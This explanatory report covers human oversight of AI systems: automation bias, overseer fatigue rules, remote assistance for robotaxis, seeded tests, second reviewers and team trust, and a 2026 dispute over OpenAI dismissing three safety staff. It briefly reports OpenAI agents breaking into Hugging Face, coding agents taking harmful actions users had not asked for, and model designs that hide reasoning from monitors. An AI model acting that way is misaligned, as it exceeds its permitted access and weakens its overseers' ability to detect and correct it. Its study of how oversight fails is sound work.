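### Professionals who go along with a biased system

Overseers sometimes let a bad output through even though they know what is wrong with the system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

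The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

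Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair model's recommendations and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair models reduced gender bias in the choices but not nationality bias. Before the task, Germans had tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians said the same of Italian applicants. Removing nationality from the model did not remove those preferences, and the professionals could override its advice.

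Inattention was probably not the main problem here. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. In the researchers' checks, the generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy and the fair ones with 85%, so a professional who wanted a bigger bonus had some reason to follow the biased advice. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

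The stakes were small, at roughly €5 per person, and the participants were making a choice with advice, not overseeing a system with a duty to catch its errors. But many real overseers face the same conflict, for example when a bank asks a loan officer both to meet a target and to watch for bias. A written rule on when to override would help that officer, as would a manager who doesn't count overrides against the target, but rest breaks won't. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. A loan officer may see a pattern in a year's totals that they never noticed in single cases.

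### Rules on breaks, phones and fatigue

The driverless-car companies have mostly replaced passive watching with requests from the cars, which removes much of the monotony behind the vigilance decrement. This does less to prevent approval out of habit. If the right answer to one kind of request is nearly always "yes", an agent may start clicking through it like a permission prompt.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey also describe rules to keep assistants alert between and during requests.

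| Company | Breaks | Distraction | When an assistant is tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation | Fatigue leave; no retaliation for reporting |
| May Mobility | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Phones out of sight and reach; no web browsing | Immediate removal from duty, without discipline |
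| Tesla | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch; more if a team lead approves | Software that detects inattention | Need not continue after reporting symptoms; "drowsy or fatigued driving" may mean dismissal |
| Waymo | Agents can log out whenever they need to | No personal devices on the operations floor | Agents log out and others take their requests |
| Zoox | Regular breaks and lunch | Supervisors watch performance in real time | No procedure described |

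Nuro describes a fatigue programme without giving its rules, and Motional doesn't mention breaks in its letter. None of the companies offers evidence that its rules reduce errors, so we have to judge the rules by how well they address the causes of those errors.

May Mobility's 75-minute interval between breaks is the most specific. Mackworth's volunteers had become much less vigilant within an hour, so 75 minutes would be too long for someone who only watches, though it may be fine for someone who answers varied requests. The company could check by comparing its assistants' errors in the first and last 15 minutes of each stretch of work. The breaks take up about 12% of the time at each seat, which a small crew has to cover.

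Letting people log out when they choose suits those who tire at different rates, and Waymo's software makes this easy by removing the agent from the pool at once. With about 70 agents on duty, colleagues hardly notice when one logs out. In a crew of three with enough work for two, one person's break leaves the other two with a queue that keeps growing, so a considerate overseer will skip the break. Scheduled breaks with planned cover are safer for small teams, and they also help people who don't realise how tired they are.

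Fitness checks before a shift, such as May Mobility's questions about sleep and sobriety, can keep an unfit person from starting but can't detect fatigue that develops later. For that, the team depends on people reporting their own fatigue, which Tesla's rules seem to discourage. Operators are allowed to stop after reporting symptoms, but they may lose their jobs if a supervisor finds them drowsy at the controls. An operator who has already struggled on for an hour therefore has a reason to keep quiet. It would be better to accept any report, however late, and discipline only people who hide the problem.

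Banning phones takes little effort and removes an obvious source of missed signals, but it doesn't make the work more interesting, and a well-staffed crew may have long gaps between requests. Overseers could fill some of those gaps by practising on past cases or reviewing logs from trips with no requests for help. Both vary the work and help to find errors, but live requests should always take priority.

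Speed targets can undo much of this. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. A slow answer can leave a car blocking the road, but a manager who looks only for slow answers will teach people to approve quickly. Unusually fast answers are worth reviewing too, especially on hard cases.

### Work that overseers want to do

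*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which people did an oversight job for the first time. The participants, in four groups of three, were all experienced at grading in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this, and the attempt left several of them feeling useless, bored or tired. One had a better experience after deciding to look for students whom the model had wrongly failed, a goal that was achievable and would benefit someone.

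When the groups designed their own interface, they asked for a clearer idea of their role. Two groups removed the "accept" button beside each mark, because it leads people to grade every test again, and kept a single button to finish the task. Others wanted to sort cases, take breaks at set points, or share strange answers with other overseers. One group called the sharing feature a "Board of Shame" and expected it to be highly motivating. A remote assistance crew could share odd road scenes in the same way, which would also spread knowledge of unusual cases.

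Some of these ideas could weaken oversight. Several participants wanted to start with the cases where the model was least confident, which is sensible for a first pass but leaves confident errors unchecked. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check. A team can let members choose the order of their work and still assign each a random share of cases they can't skip. The workshops had 12 participants and one short task, so they can show what frustrates new overseers, but they did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

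### The school bus in Austin

A case in Texas shows how a self-driving car's request to a person can fail even when the question is sensible and the person answers it. The facts so far come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still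 extended and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The agent's answer was wrong, and the car acted on it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems fair for this kind of advice, because a car can find a clear path past a stopped bus even when passing is illegal and a child is about to step into the road.

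The agent who gave the wrong answer worked at an American centre, so in the dispute over Waymo's overseas staff, the error can't count as evidence against the agents in the Philippines.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said "No". The agent may have had a poor view, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was about to leave. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines two questions (is this a school bus, and are its signals active?) and it is unclear which one the agent was answering. The senator's office raises the possibility that a delayed connection gave the agent outdated information. It is also unclear how long the agent had been on shift, or how many similar questions other agents had answered correctly.

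The car's software is under scrutiny too. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December 2025 Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. By then Waymo had also recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The January incident came a month after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another passing in Austin on 25 March, which the NTSB is also examining. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that the full findings could take one to two years from January 2026, when the investigation opened.

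Waymo could change the request without waiting for them. It could split the question in two and show the agent a close view of the stop arms. It could also require a second agent to agree before a car stopped for a possible school bus moves off. The car is already standing still, so waiting a few more seconds makes little difference.

### Measuring misses with seeded tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists can certify oversight that doesn't work. An auditor using one might check on paper that a company has a stop button and that its overseers have attended a course on automation bias. The alternative is to observe whether overseers detect wrong outputs, which costs more and requires some skill in designing experiments.

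Airports have used seeded tests for years. At many security checkpoints, software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener reports it, they see a message that the threat was artificial. If they let the bag through, the software records a miss and notifies them.

A remote assistance crew can do the same by putting a recorded request into an agent's queue without forwarding the reply. In a hospital, the team could give a radiologist an old scan with a false reading from the AI tool. Someone has to remove the test case before it reaches a patient's file, and real cases must not wait behind it. Overseers should know the tests exist, but not when they will come or what they will look like.

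A clean record on a small number of tests can mislead. If an overseer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. An overseer who misses 5% of errors like those tested would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of a clean record over 59 tests, and one who misses more would have a smaller chance. No misses in 59 tests therefore supports a miss rate under 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 tests, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

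| Misses found | Tests needed to support a miss rate under 5% | Tests needed to support a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With one seeded case per shift, an overseer on Aurora's rota would need about 17 weeks to complete 59 tests. A team of ten could complete 59 in six shifts each, but the pooled result would give only the team's average miss rate. If nine overseers miss 1% of errors and the tenth misses 40%, the average is 4.9%. So the team can use the pooled figure as an early warning and the individual figures, which take longer to collect, to decide who needs coaching.

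The tests also change the miss rate they measure, mostly for the better. If real errors turn up once in 1,000 cases and the team adds one seeded error per 100, overseers see errors about 11 times as often. According to Wolfe's results, they should then miss a smaller share of them. This benefit will probably fade if the tests stop, so a team shouldn't run them for a month and then rely on the measured miss rate for a year.

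Artificial cases cover only errors that somebody has thought of, which is a serious weakness. Overseers who catch every seeded error may still miss a kind that nobody has seen before. They may also learn to spot the artificial cases if these have a recognisable look. Using fresh errors from recent incidents helps with both problems, but the team also needs to search real cases.

### Why reviewing escalated cases hides misses

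Many teams check quality by reviewing cases someone has already flagged. This is convenient, but it gives them almost no information about the miss rate.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseers escalate 260 outputs, 60 wrong and 200 right. A reviewer who goes through all 260 will conclude that the overseers are too cautious, since most of their escalations were unnecessary. The other 40 errors are among the 9,740 outputs that nobody escalated, so the true miss rate is 40%. The reviewer can't discover this from the escalated outputs alone, however carefully they check them.

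The reviewer has to draw a random sample from the 9,740. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about two errors, which implies roughly 40 in total, but there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none. For a more reliable estimate, the team can take a larger sample or sample more heavily where errors are likely, such as the days after a software update, as long as it corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. The team can also count misses that later events reveal, such as when a patient returns with a bleed that no one reported.

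Audits of remote assistance sessions, such as May Mobility's, have the same gap. They could reveal an answer like the one in Austin, but they leave out every trip without a request for help.

Anthropic's figures from real use need the same caution. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both percentages leave out harmful sessions that the systems didn't flag, and the share missed may differ between the two groups.

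### What a second reviewer adds

Having a second person review every case can reduce the number of missed errors. If two people each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2). In practice the figure is usually higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot and the reviewers' mistakes are therefore rarely independent.

If both people have the miss rate *p* and their misses have the correlation *r*, the share of errors that both miss is

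p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, the chance that both people miss a problem is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second person catches 80% of the first person's misses when their errors are independent, but only 40% when the correlation is 0.5.

Anthropic's experiment provides real data for this calculation, with the testers as one reviewer and the classifier as the other. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those 116. Both therefore missed 110, or 10.4% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 9.5%, so the correlation was low, at about 0.09. The human check still added almost nothing because the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, which shows that a second reviewer has to be good at catching them as well as make different errors from the first.

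Error rates also depend on how the team combines the two answers. The 4% figure assumes that either reviewer can stop a case alone. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, that rule raises false alarms to as much as 19%. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms, but if their mistakes are independent, 36% of errors get through, more than with one reviewer. This arithmetic supports letting one person stop a system but requiring two to restart it.

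Several things make errors more correlated in a close team. Members learned from the same instructor and practised on the same cases, so they have the same blind spots. They work the same shifts and get tired at the same time. Someone who hears a respected colleague's opinion first will often find reasons to agree with it. Two reviewers may also each check less carefully because they expect the other to catch anything serious. If both see the AI system's answer before forming their own, it can mislead them in the same way.

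The team can lower the correlation between reviewers' errors without giving up the familiarity that makes it work well. The second reviewer should judge the case before seeing the first reviewer's answer and, where possible, before seeing the system's. Someone from another shift or with a different background makes a better second reviewer than the person at the next desk. To check whether such changes help, the team can give the same seeded errors to two overseers working separately and count how often both miss them. A good estimate requires many cases. With a joint miss rate of 12%, 100 seeded errors would produce only about 12 shared misses.

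Few teams can review everything twice. A second review is best kept for rare decisions that could do serious harm and can wait a little, such as telling a stopped car to pass a bus or closing a report of a threat. If thousands of routine cases also needed one, tired colleagues would probably click through them without checking.

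## Building trust without losing mutual checks

A second reviewer prevents errors only if they are willing to tell the first that an answer is wrong. In a small team, the first reviewer may be a friend of the second, or the person who trained them. Overseers need enough trust to speak up and to accept correction, but they can trust each other so much that they stop checking each other's work.

To trust someone is to depend on them without being able to check everything they do. Members of an oversight team trust one another to read each case properly and to admit when they haven't. The team trusts management to back an overseer who stops the system, and management trusts the team not to misuse its access. Passengers, patients and regulators have to trust a team they never see at work. Strengthening one kind of trust can weaken another. For example, a close team may hide a member's mistakes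 from its manager, and a team may stop reporting mistakes if its manager names people in public to reassure passengers.

### How much trust and cohesion help

Cohesion is the members' attachment to the team and its task. *Cohesion and Performance in Groups* (Beal, Cohen and colleagues, 2003) combined earlier studies and found that cohesion correlated at about .30 with how well members carried out their work, but only about .17 with the results, which also depend on luck and other people. The correlation was stronger in teams whose members relied heavily on each other's work.

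*Trust and Team Performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found an average correlation of .30 between trust among members and team performance. If trust and performance both follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for trust has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for performance. The correlation was stronger when members depended on each other and had different skills or different amounts of authority. A remote assistant who answers each request alone therefore probably gains less from trusting colleagues than two overseers who must agree before they restart a system.

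The link between trust and team performance doesn't prove that building trust improves performance. Success may make people like and trust each other, and a good manager or a manageable workload may produce both trust and good results. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1994) compared studies that had measured teams more than once, and found that performance predicted later cohesion better than cohesion predicted later performance. De Jong and colleagues found that the link with trust remained after they allowed for past performance and trust in the leader. This makes it less likely that success explains the whole link, but other causes remain possible. A team that keeps missing errors should therefore check its workload and tools before spending money on team-building.

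### Crews that have worked together before

The case for keeping the same people together comes largely from aviation. In a 1994 safety study, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, the National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. For 15 of them, the Board knew how long the captain and first officer had flown together. Eleven of those 15 happened on the pair's first day together.

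That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all days are first days. If pilots stay together for three days at a time, a third of their days are first days, and 11 or more of the 15 accidents would fall on first days by chance about 0.2% of the time. If pairs last two days, the chance rises to 6%. So the result probably isn't a coincidence, but 15 accidents are too few to show how large the danger is. The Board also found that in 31 of the 37 accidents, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. New partners may find monitoring and challenging harder because they don't yet know what is normal for the other person.

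In the NASA study *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III*, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) put 20 airline crews in a simulator and gave them a mechanical failure to handle. Half had just finished a demanding three-day trip, and half had been off duty for at least three days. The crews coming off the trip were more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance higher, and their members talked to each other more. Further analysis suggested the main reason was that these pilots had recently flown together.

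This suggests that a rota which gives everyone perfect rest but a new partner every night has a drawback that is easy to miss. It doesn't justify longer shifts, because the pilots had one unusual event to handle and knew that researchers were watching, which would keep most people alert.

Familiarity also seems to help in office work. For *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Huckman, Staats and Upton studied projects at an Indian software company, measuring familiarity by how often each pair of team members had worked together before. Teams with more familiarity performed better, while members' years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance. In a later article for managers, Huckman and Staats wrote that a 50% increase in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from the budget. The company didn't assign people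 to teams at random, so some of the association may reflect managers keeping good teams together.

By this measure, overseers who meet only at shift changes are still almost strangers, no matter how long they have been colleagues. Joint simulations would give them some experience of handling a case together.

### When trust replaces checking

People check less on colleagues they trust. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Claus Langfred (2004) studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members of high-trust teams monitored each other less. This did little harm when the work was closely shared, because people saw each other's mistakes anyway. But high-trust teams performed worse when members had a lot of freedom to work alone.

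Many overseers work under the same conditions that caused problems for Langfred's students. A reviewer reads a conversation alone and closes the case, and no colleague will see what they missed unless someone has arranged a second look. Langfred's students were not overseeing anything dangerous, however, and his result should be weighed against the positive average that De Jong and colleagues found.

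A team's members can also relax their standards together. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never erode the seals, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety. When it happened again, they took the earlier safe landings as support for the same conclusion, and they came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

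On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation. A seal failed soon after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan argues that the people involved did not notice the drift because they were mostly following their procedures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on poor communication and flawed decisions by managers. Both explanations can be right. An oversight team could drift in the same way if an AI tool kept producing a strange but harmless output. After 50 such cases, nobody would report the next one, even though it might be harmful.

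### Checks that don't depend on suspicion

Some remedies, most obviously rotation, make team members less familiar with each other, so a team has to decide how much familiarity to give up. A team of ten has 45 pairs of colleagues. Replacing two people leaves 28 of those pairs intact (62%), while replacing five leaves only 10 (22%). Replacing two people a year would therefore bring in new perspectives while keeping most of what members know about each other, though each newcomer has to be vetted and trained.

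A cheaper option is to keep the team and rotate the pairs. Ten overseers can work in five pairs and change partners every month, so each works with all nine colleagues before any pair repeats. On Aurora's rota of seven shifts a fortnight, only about one shift in 15 would be the first with a new partner. The team can schedule those first shifts for a quiet time of the week.

Written dissent helps when a concern has to reach senior decision-makers. Thiokol's final message to NASA recommended launching Challenger, and the officials who made the decision didn't know that the company's engineers had argued against it. If an overseer's objection has to be sent with the recommendation, the person deciding will at least see it. As with second reviews, overseers should write down their view before they hear anyone else's. A form that only dissenters fill in will mark them out as difficult, so those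 who agree should fill it in too.

A decision log helps prevent drift if it records exceptions and the reasons for them. For the strange output above, the team might write down that it accepts up to five cases a month and will reconsider by a certain date. If the count reaches eight, someone has to explain why eight is now acceptable. The log loses its value if people write "as before" in the reason field. Someone from outside the shift could catch this by reading the log each month.

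The two-person rule is easiest to accept when it applies to everyone. When a manager requires a second signature only for people they doubt, each request is an accusation. Requiring two people for every restart and every bulk change of permissions, including the team leader's, lets an overseer check a friend's work without offending anyone. New members should learn the rule in their first week as part of the job, before it could seem aimed at anyone in particular.

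A team can test whether reviewers still catch each other's mistakes after they become friends by sometimes showing the second reviewer a deliberately wrong answer under the first reviewer's name. With 50 tests of new pairs and 50 of long-standing pairs, the difference between the two groups' catch rates would typically vary by about nine percentage points by chance. If new pairs caught 80% of the wrong answers and long-standing pairs caught 60%, the team would have good reason to change partners more often.

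### Why better units report more mistakes

Checking works much better if people also report their own errors. Amy Edmondson has studied psychological safety, the shared belief that one can admit errors and disagree without being punished.

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals while a medical team counted medication errors there. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors, but they had more. The counts varied about tenfold between units.

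She suspected that the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes, not that they were making more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the counts. In the more open units, nurses said they could tell the manager about an error and get help, while in others they expected blame.

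Eight units is a small sample, and differences between patients may explain some of the variation. The study also couldn't show how many errors actually happened in each unit. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a team by the number of mistakes it reports. Suppose one crew makes 40 mistakes and reports 30 of them, while another makes 60 and reports 12. A manager who compares reports will think the first crew is two and a half times as bad. A better measure is the share of mistakes found in random audits that the overseer had already reported. That share should be about 75% in the first crew and 20% in the second.

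Rank affects who feels able to speak up. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller where leaders asked for other people's views and responded well to them. A remote assistance crew may have a similar gap between senior specialists and agents who work for an outside vendor. The agents answer most of the requests, so the crew could miss many problems if they stay silent.

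A team can have psychological safety and still impose consequences. An overseer who sells camera footage has committed deliberate misconduct, not an honest mistake, and one who keeps failing the same kind of case needs to stop handling it. People can accept such limits if they know them in advance.

### What happens to an overseer who errs

The companies that answered Senator Markey differ in what they do after an assistant makes a mistake.

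| Company | First response | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Investigates how the error occurred | Changes to tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | Turns the event into a simulation and counsels the assistant one to one | Dismissal if the problem persists or is severe enough |
| Tesla | Takes the operator off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in knowledge | Return to duty after the coaching |
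| Waymo | Withdraws certification at once | Remedial training before any more live requests |

Waymo's rule of instant decertification stops an agent who has misunderstood a traffic law from repeating the error, perhaps within minutes. But it also gives agents a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 12 small mistakes a year and audits catch one in ten. An agent who reports every mistake will lose certification 12 times a year, compared with about once for an agent who reports none. Waymo doesn't say whether it treats self-reported mistakes differently.

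Tesla's approach has a milder version of the same problem, because coaching sounds less like a penalty. May Mobility's simulations let the whole crew learn from one person's error, but people may be slow to volunteer examples when the process can end in dismissal. The company's letter does not define "sufficiently severe".

Aurora's letter puts the most emphasis on causes outside the person. Interiano describes an investigation that examines how the error happened and can lead the company to change its tools. Such causes can include a badly worded question, like the one put to Waymo's agent in Austin, which asked two things at once. Retraining the agent would not fix the question. Aurora also tracks every safety concern that employees report until someone resolves it, and prohibits retaliation for reporting. The letter doesn't explain what happens to a specialist whose error was careless.

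American aviation has dealt with this conflict since 1976. Pilots can report a mistake to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else uses the report. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An oversight team could similarly let people who promptly report an honest mistake keep their certificate while they practise that type of case, unless the mistake shows that they can't safely continue. The team would be stricter about mistakes that only an audit uncovers.

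### A debrief, step by step

A debrief is a short meeting in which people review something they have just done and decide what to change. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about three-quarters of teams that don't debrief. The meetings averaged about 18 minutes. Many of the studies used simulations and measured performance soon afterwards, so a working team should expect a smaller gain.

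Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a meeting as a debrief only if participants took part actively, aimed to learn rather than judge, discussed specific events, and used more than one source of information. A supervisor who reads out a list of errors meets almost none of these conditions.

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a fire engine one evening and requests a path. The agent suggests passing on the left. The car begins to move, detects a hose across the lane and stops again, and a firefighter has to wave it back. Nobody is hurt. The next day, five members of the crew meet for 20 minutes in the overlap between shifts. A colleague leads the meeting instead of the agent's manager, because the manager also writes the agent's appraisal.

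The leader begins by explaining that the purpose is to find changes to make and that nothing anyone says will go into an appraisal. Everyone then watches the recording exactly as the agent saw it, up to the moment of the decision, and writes down what they would have done. Three of the five would also have sent the car to the left. The exercise takes about five minutes and makes people much less likely to claim afterwards that the hose was obvious.

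Next the agent explains what they saw and what they expected. They had looked for people in the road and found none, and two other requests were waiting. The leader opens the log and the view from another camera. The hose was visible in that view, but the agent's screen showed that view only on request. A colleague mentions that she always opens that view at fire scenes, which the course never taught.

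The crew agrees that, starting that night, agents will open the second camera view for fire scenes before suggesting a path. The leader will also ask the engineers to show that view automatically, and will report their answer at the next debrief. If the crew never hears back, they will conclude that these meetings are for show. The team should also debrief some cases that went well, or people will assume that an invitation to a debrief means someone is in trouble.

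### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

In the autumn of 2026, trust broke down publicly between OpenAI and three of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. They worked on the systemic layer of oversight. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and Korbak and Balesni helped to investigate. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

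*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times, is the fullest account, and it describes disagreements that began before the dismissals. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while a vice-president wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. All three employees say they had also raised concerns about new model designs that could make a system's reasoning harder to read. Today's models write out intermediate steps, which overseers use to find out why an agent misbehaved.

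On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face incident. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

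The Journal first reported the news on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later, each gave a different account of what the company had told them.

- Korbak said that OpenAI fired him over the way he had communicated with METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".
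- Balesni said that on his exit call the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang said that the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

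In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. They wrote that OpenAI was still making its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

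OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In its 9 October reply, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter. It added that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but also had other reasons for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the mailbox was not itself the problem.

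The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, but it could still have given the three a written explanation in private, which they say it never did. The three have an obvious interest in their own version, and disappearing messages removed a record that might have cleared them. Korbak calls such messages "basic security best practice", but they hide conversations from honest auditors as well as thieves, so they are a poor choice for people with access to sensitive systems. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

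There is less evidence about the effect on colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted by CNBC (2026), that they also worried about searches of their personal phones. After the Journal's investigation, The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported Wang's fear that employees won't dare to tell auditors what is going on. These accounts all come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Still, even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff if they can't tell which rule their colleague broke.

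Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* covers an earlier such case at the company, the reported dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. It was also unclear then what the two had allegedly leaked.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom, why that was a reason to fire them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that new models were poorly monitored during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move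 fast so the models could ship on time.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the dismissals did not end that relationship as the three had feared. According to thezvi, an AI newsletter, all three still called the terms a retreat from Altman's September promise of nearly the same access as an employee. California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

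Much of the argument is about what the rules were in August and September. An organisation can settle its rules before it lets an outsider in by listing the information that must stay inside, providing one channel that keeps a record, and naming a person who answers doubtful cases the same day. If it later suspects a leak, it can treat the case like any other removal from duty, suspending access at once and giving written reasons afterwards. Someone who took no part in the earlier disagreements should then decide whether to dismiss the employee. The organisation should then tell the rest of the team which rule was broken, without revealing the secret, so that they know what they may still say to an auditor.

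## Keeping members and preparing for departures

An oversight team loses most of what a member knows when that person resigns or is dismissed. Better pay and working conditions prevent some departures, but others will happen anyway, so the team also has to be able to work without any one of its members.

### What two departures a year cost a team of ten

Suppose each member of a team of ten has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The team should expect two departures that year, and the chance that nobody leaves is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If hiring, vetting and training a replacement takes four months, the team will be short by an average of two-thirds of a person over the year (2 × 4 ÷ 12).

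| Yearly turnover | Chance that nobody leaves | Chance that three or more leave | Average shortage | Weeks a year with at least two empty positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.33 people | 2.3 |
| 20% | 11% | 32% | 0.67 people | 7.5 |
| 30% | 3% | 62% | 1 person | 13.7 |

The last column assumes that people leave at random times of the year.

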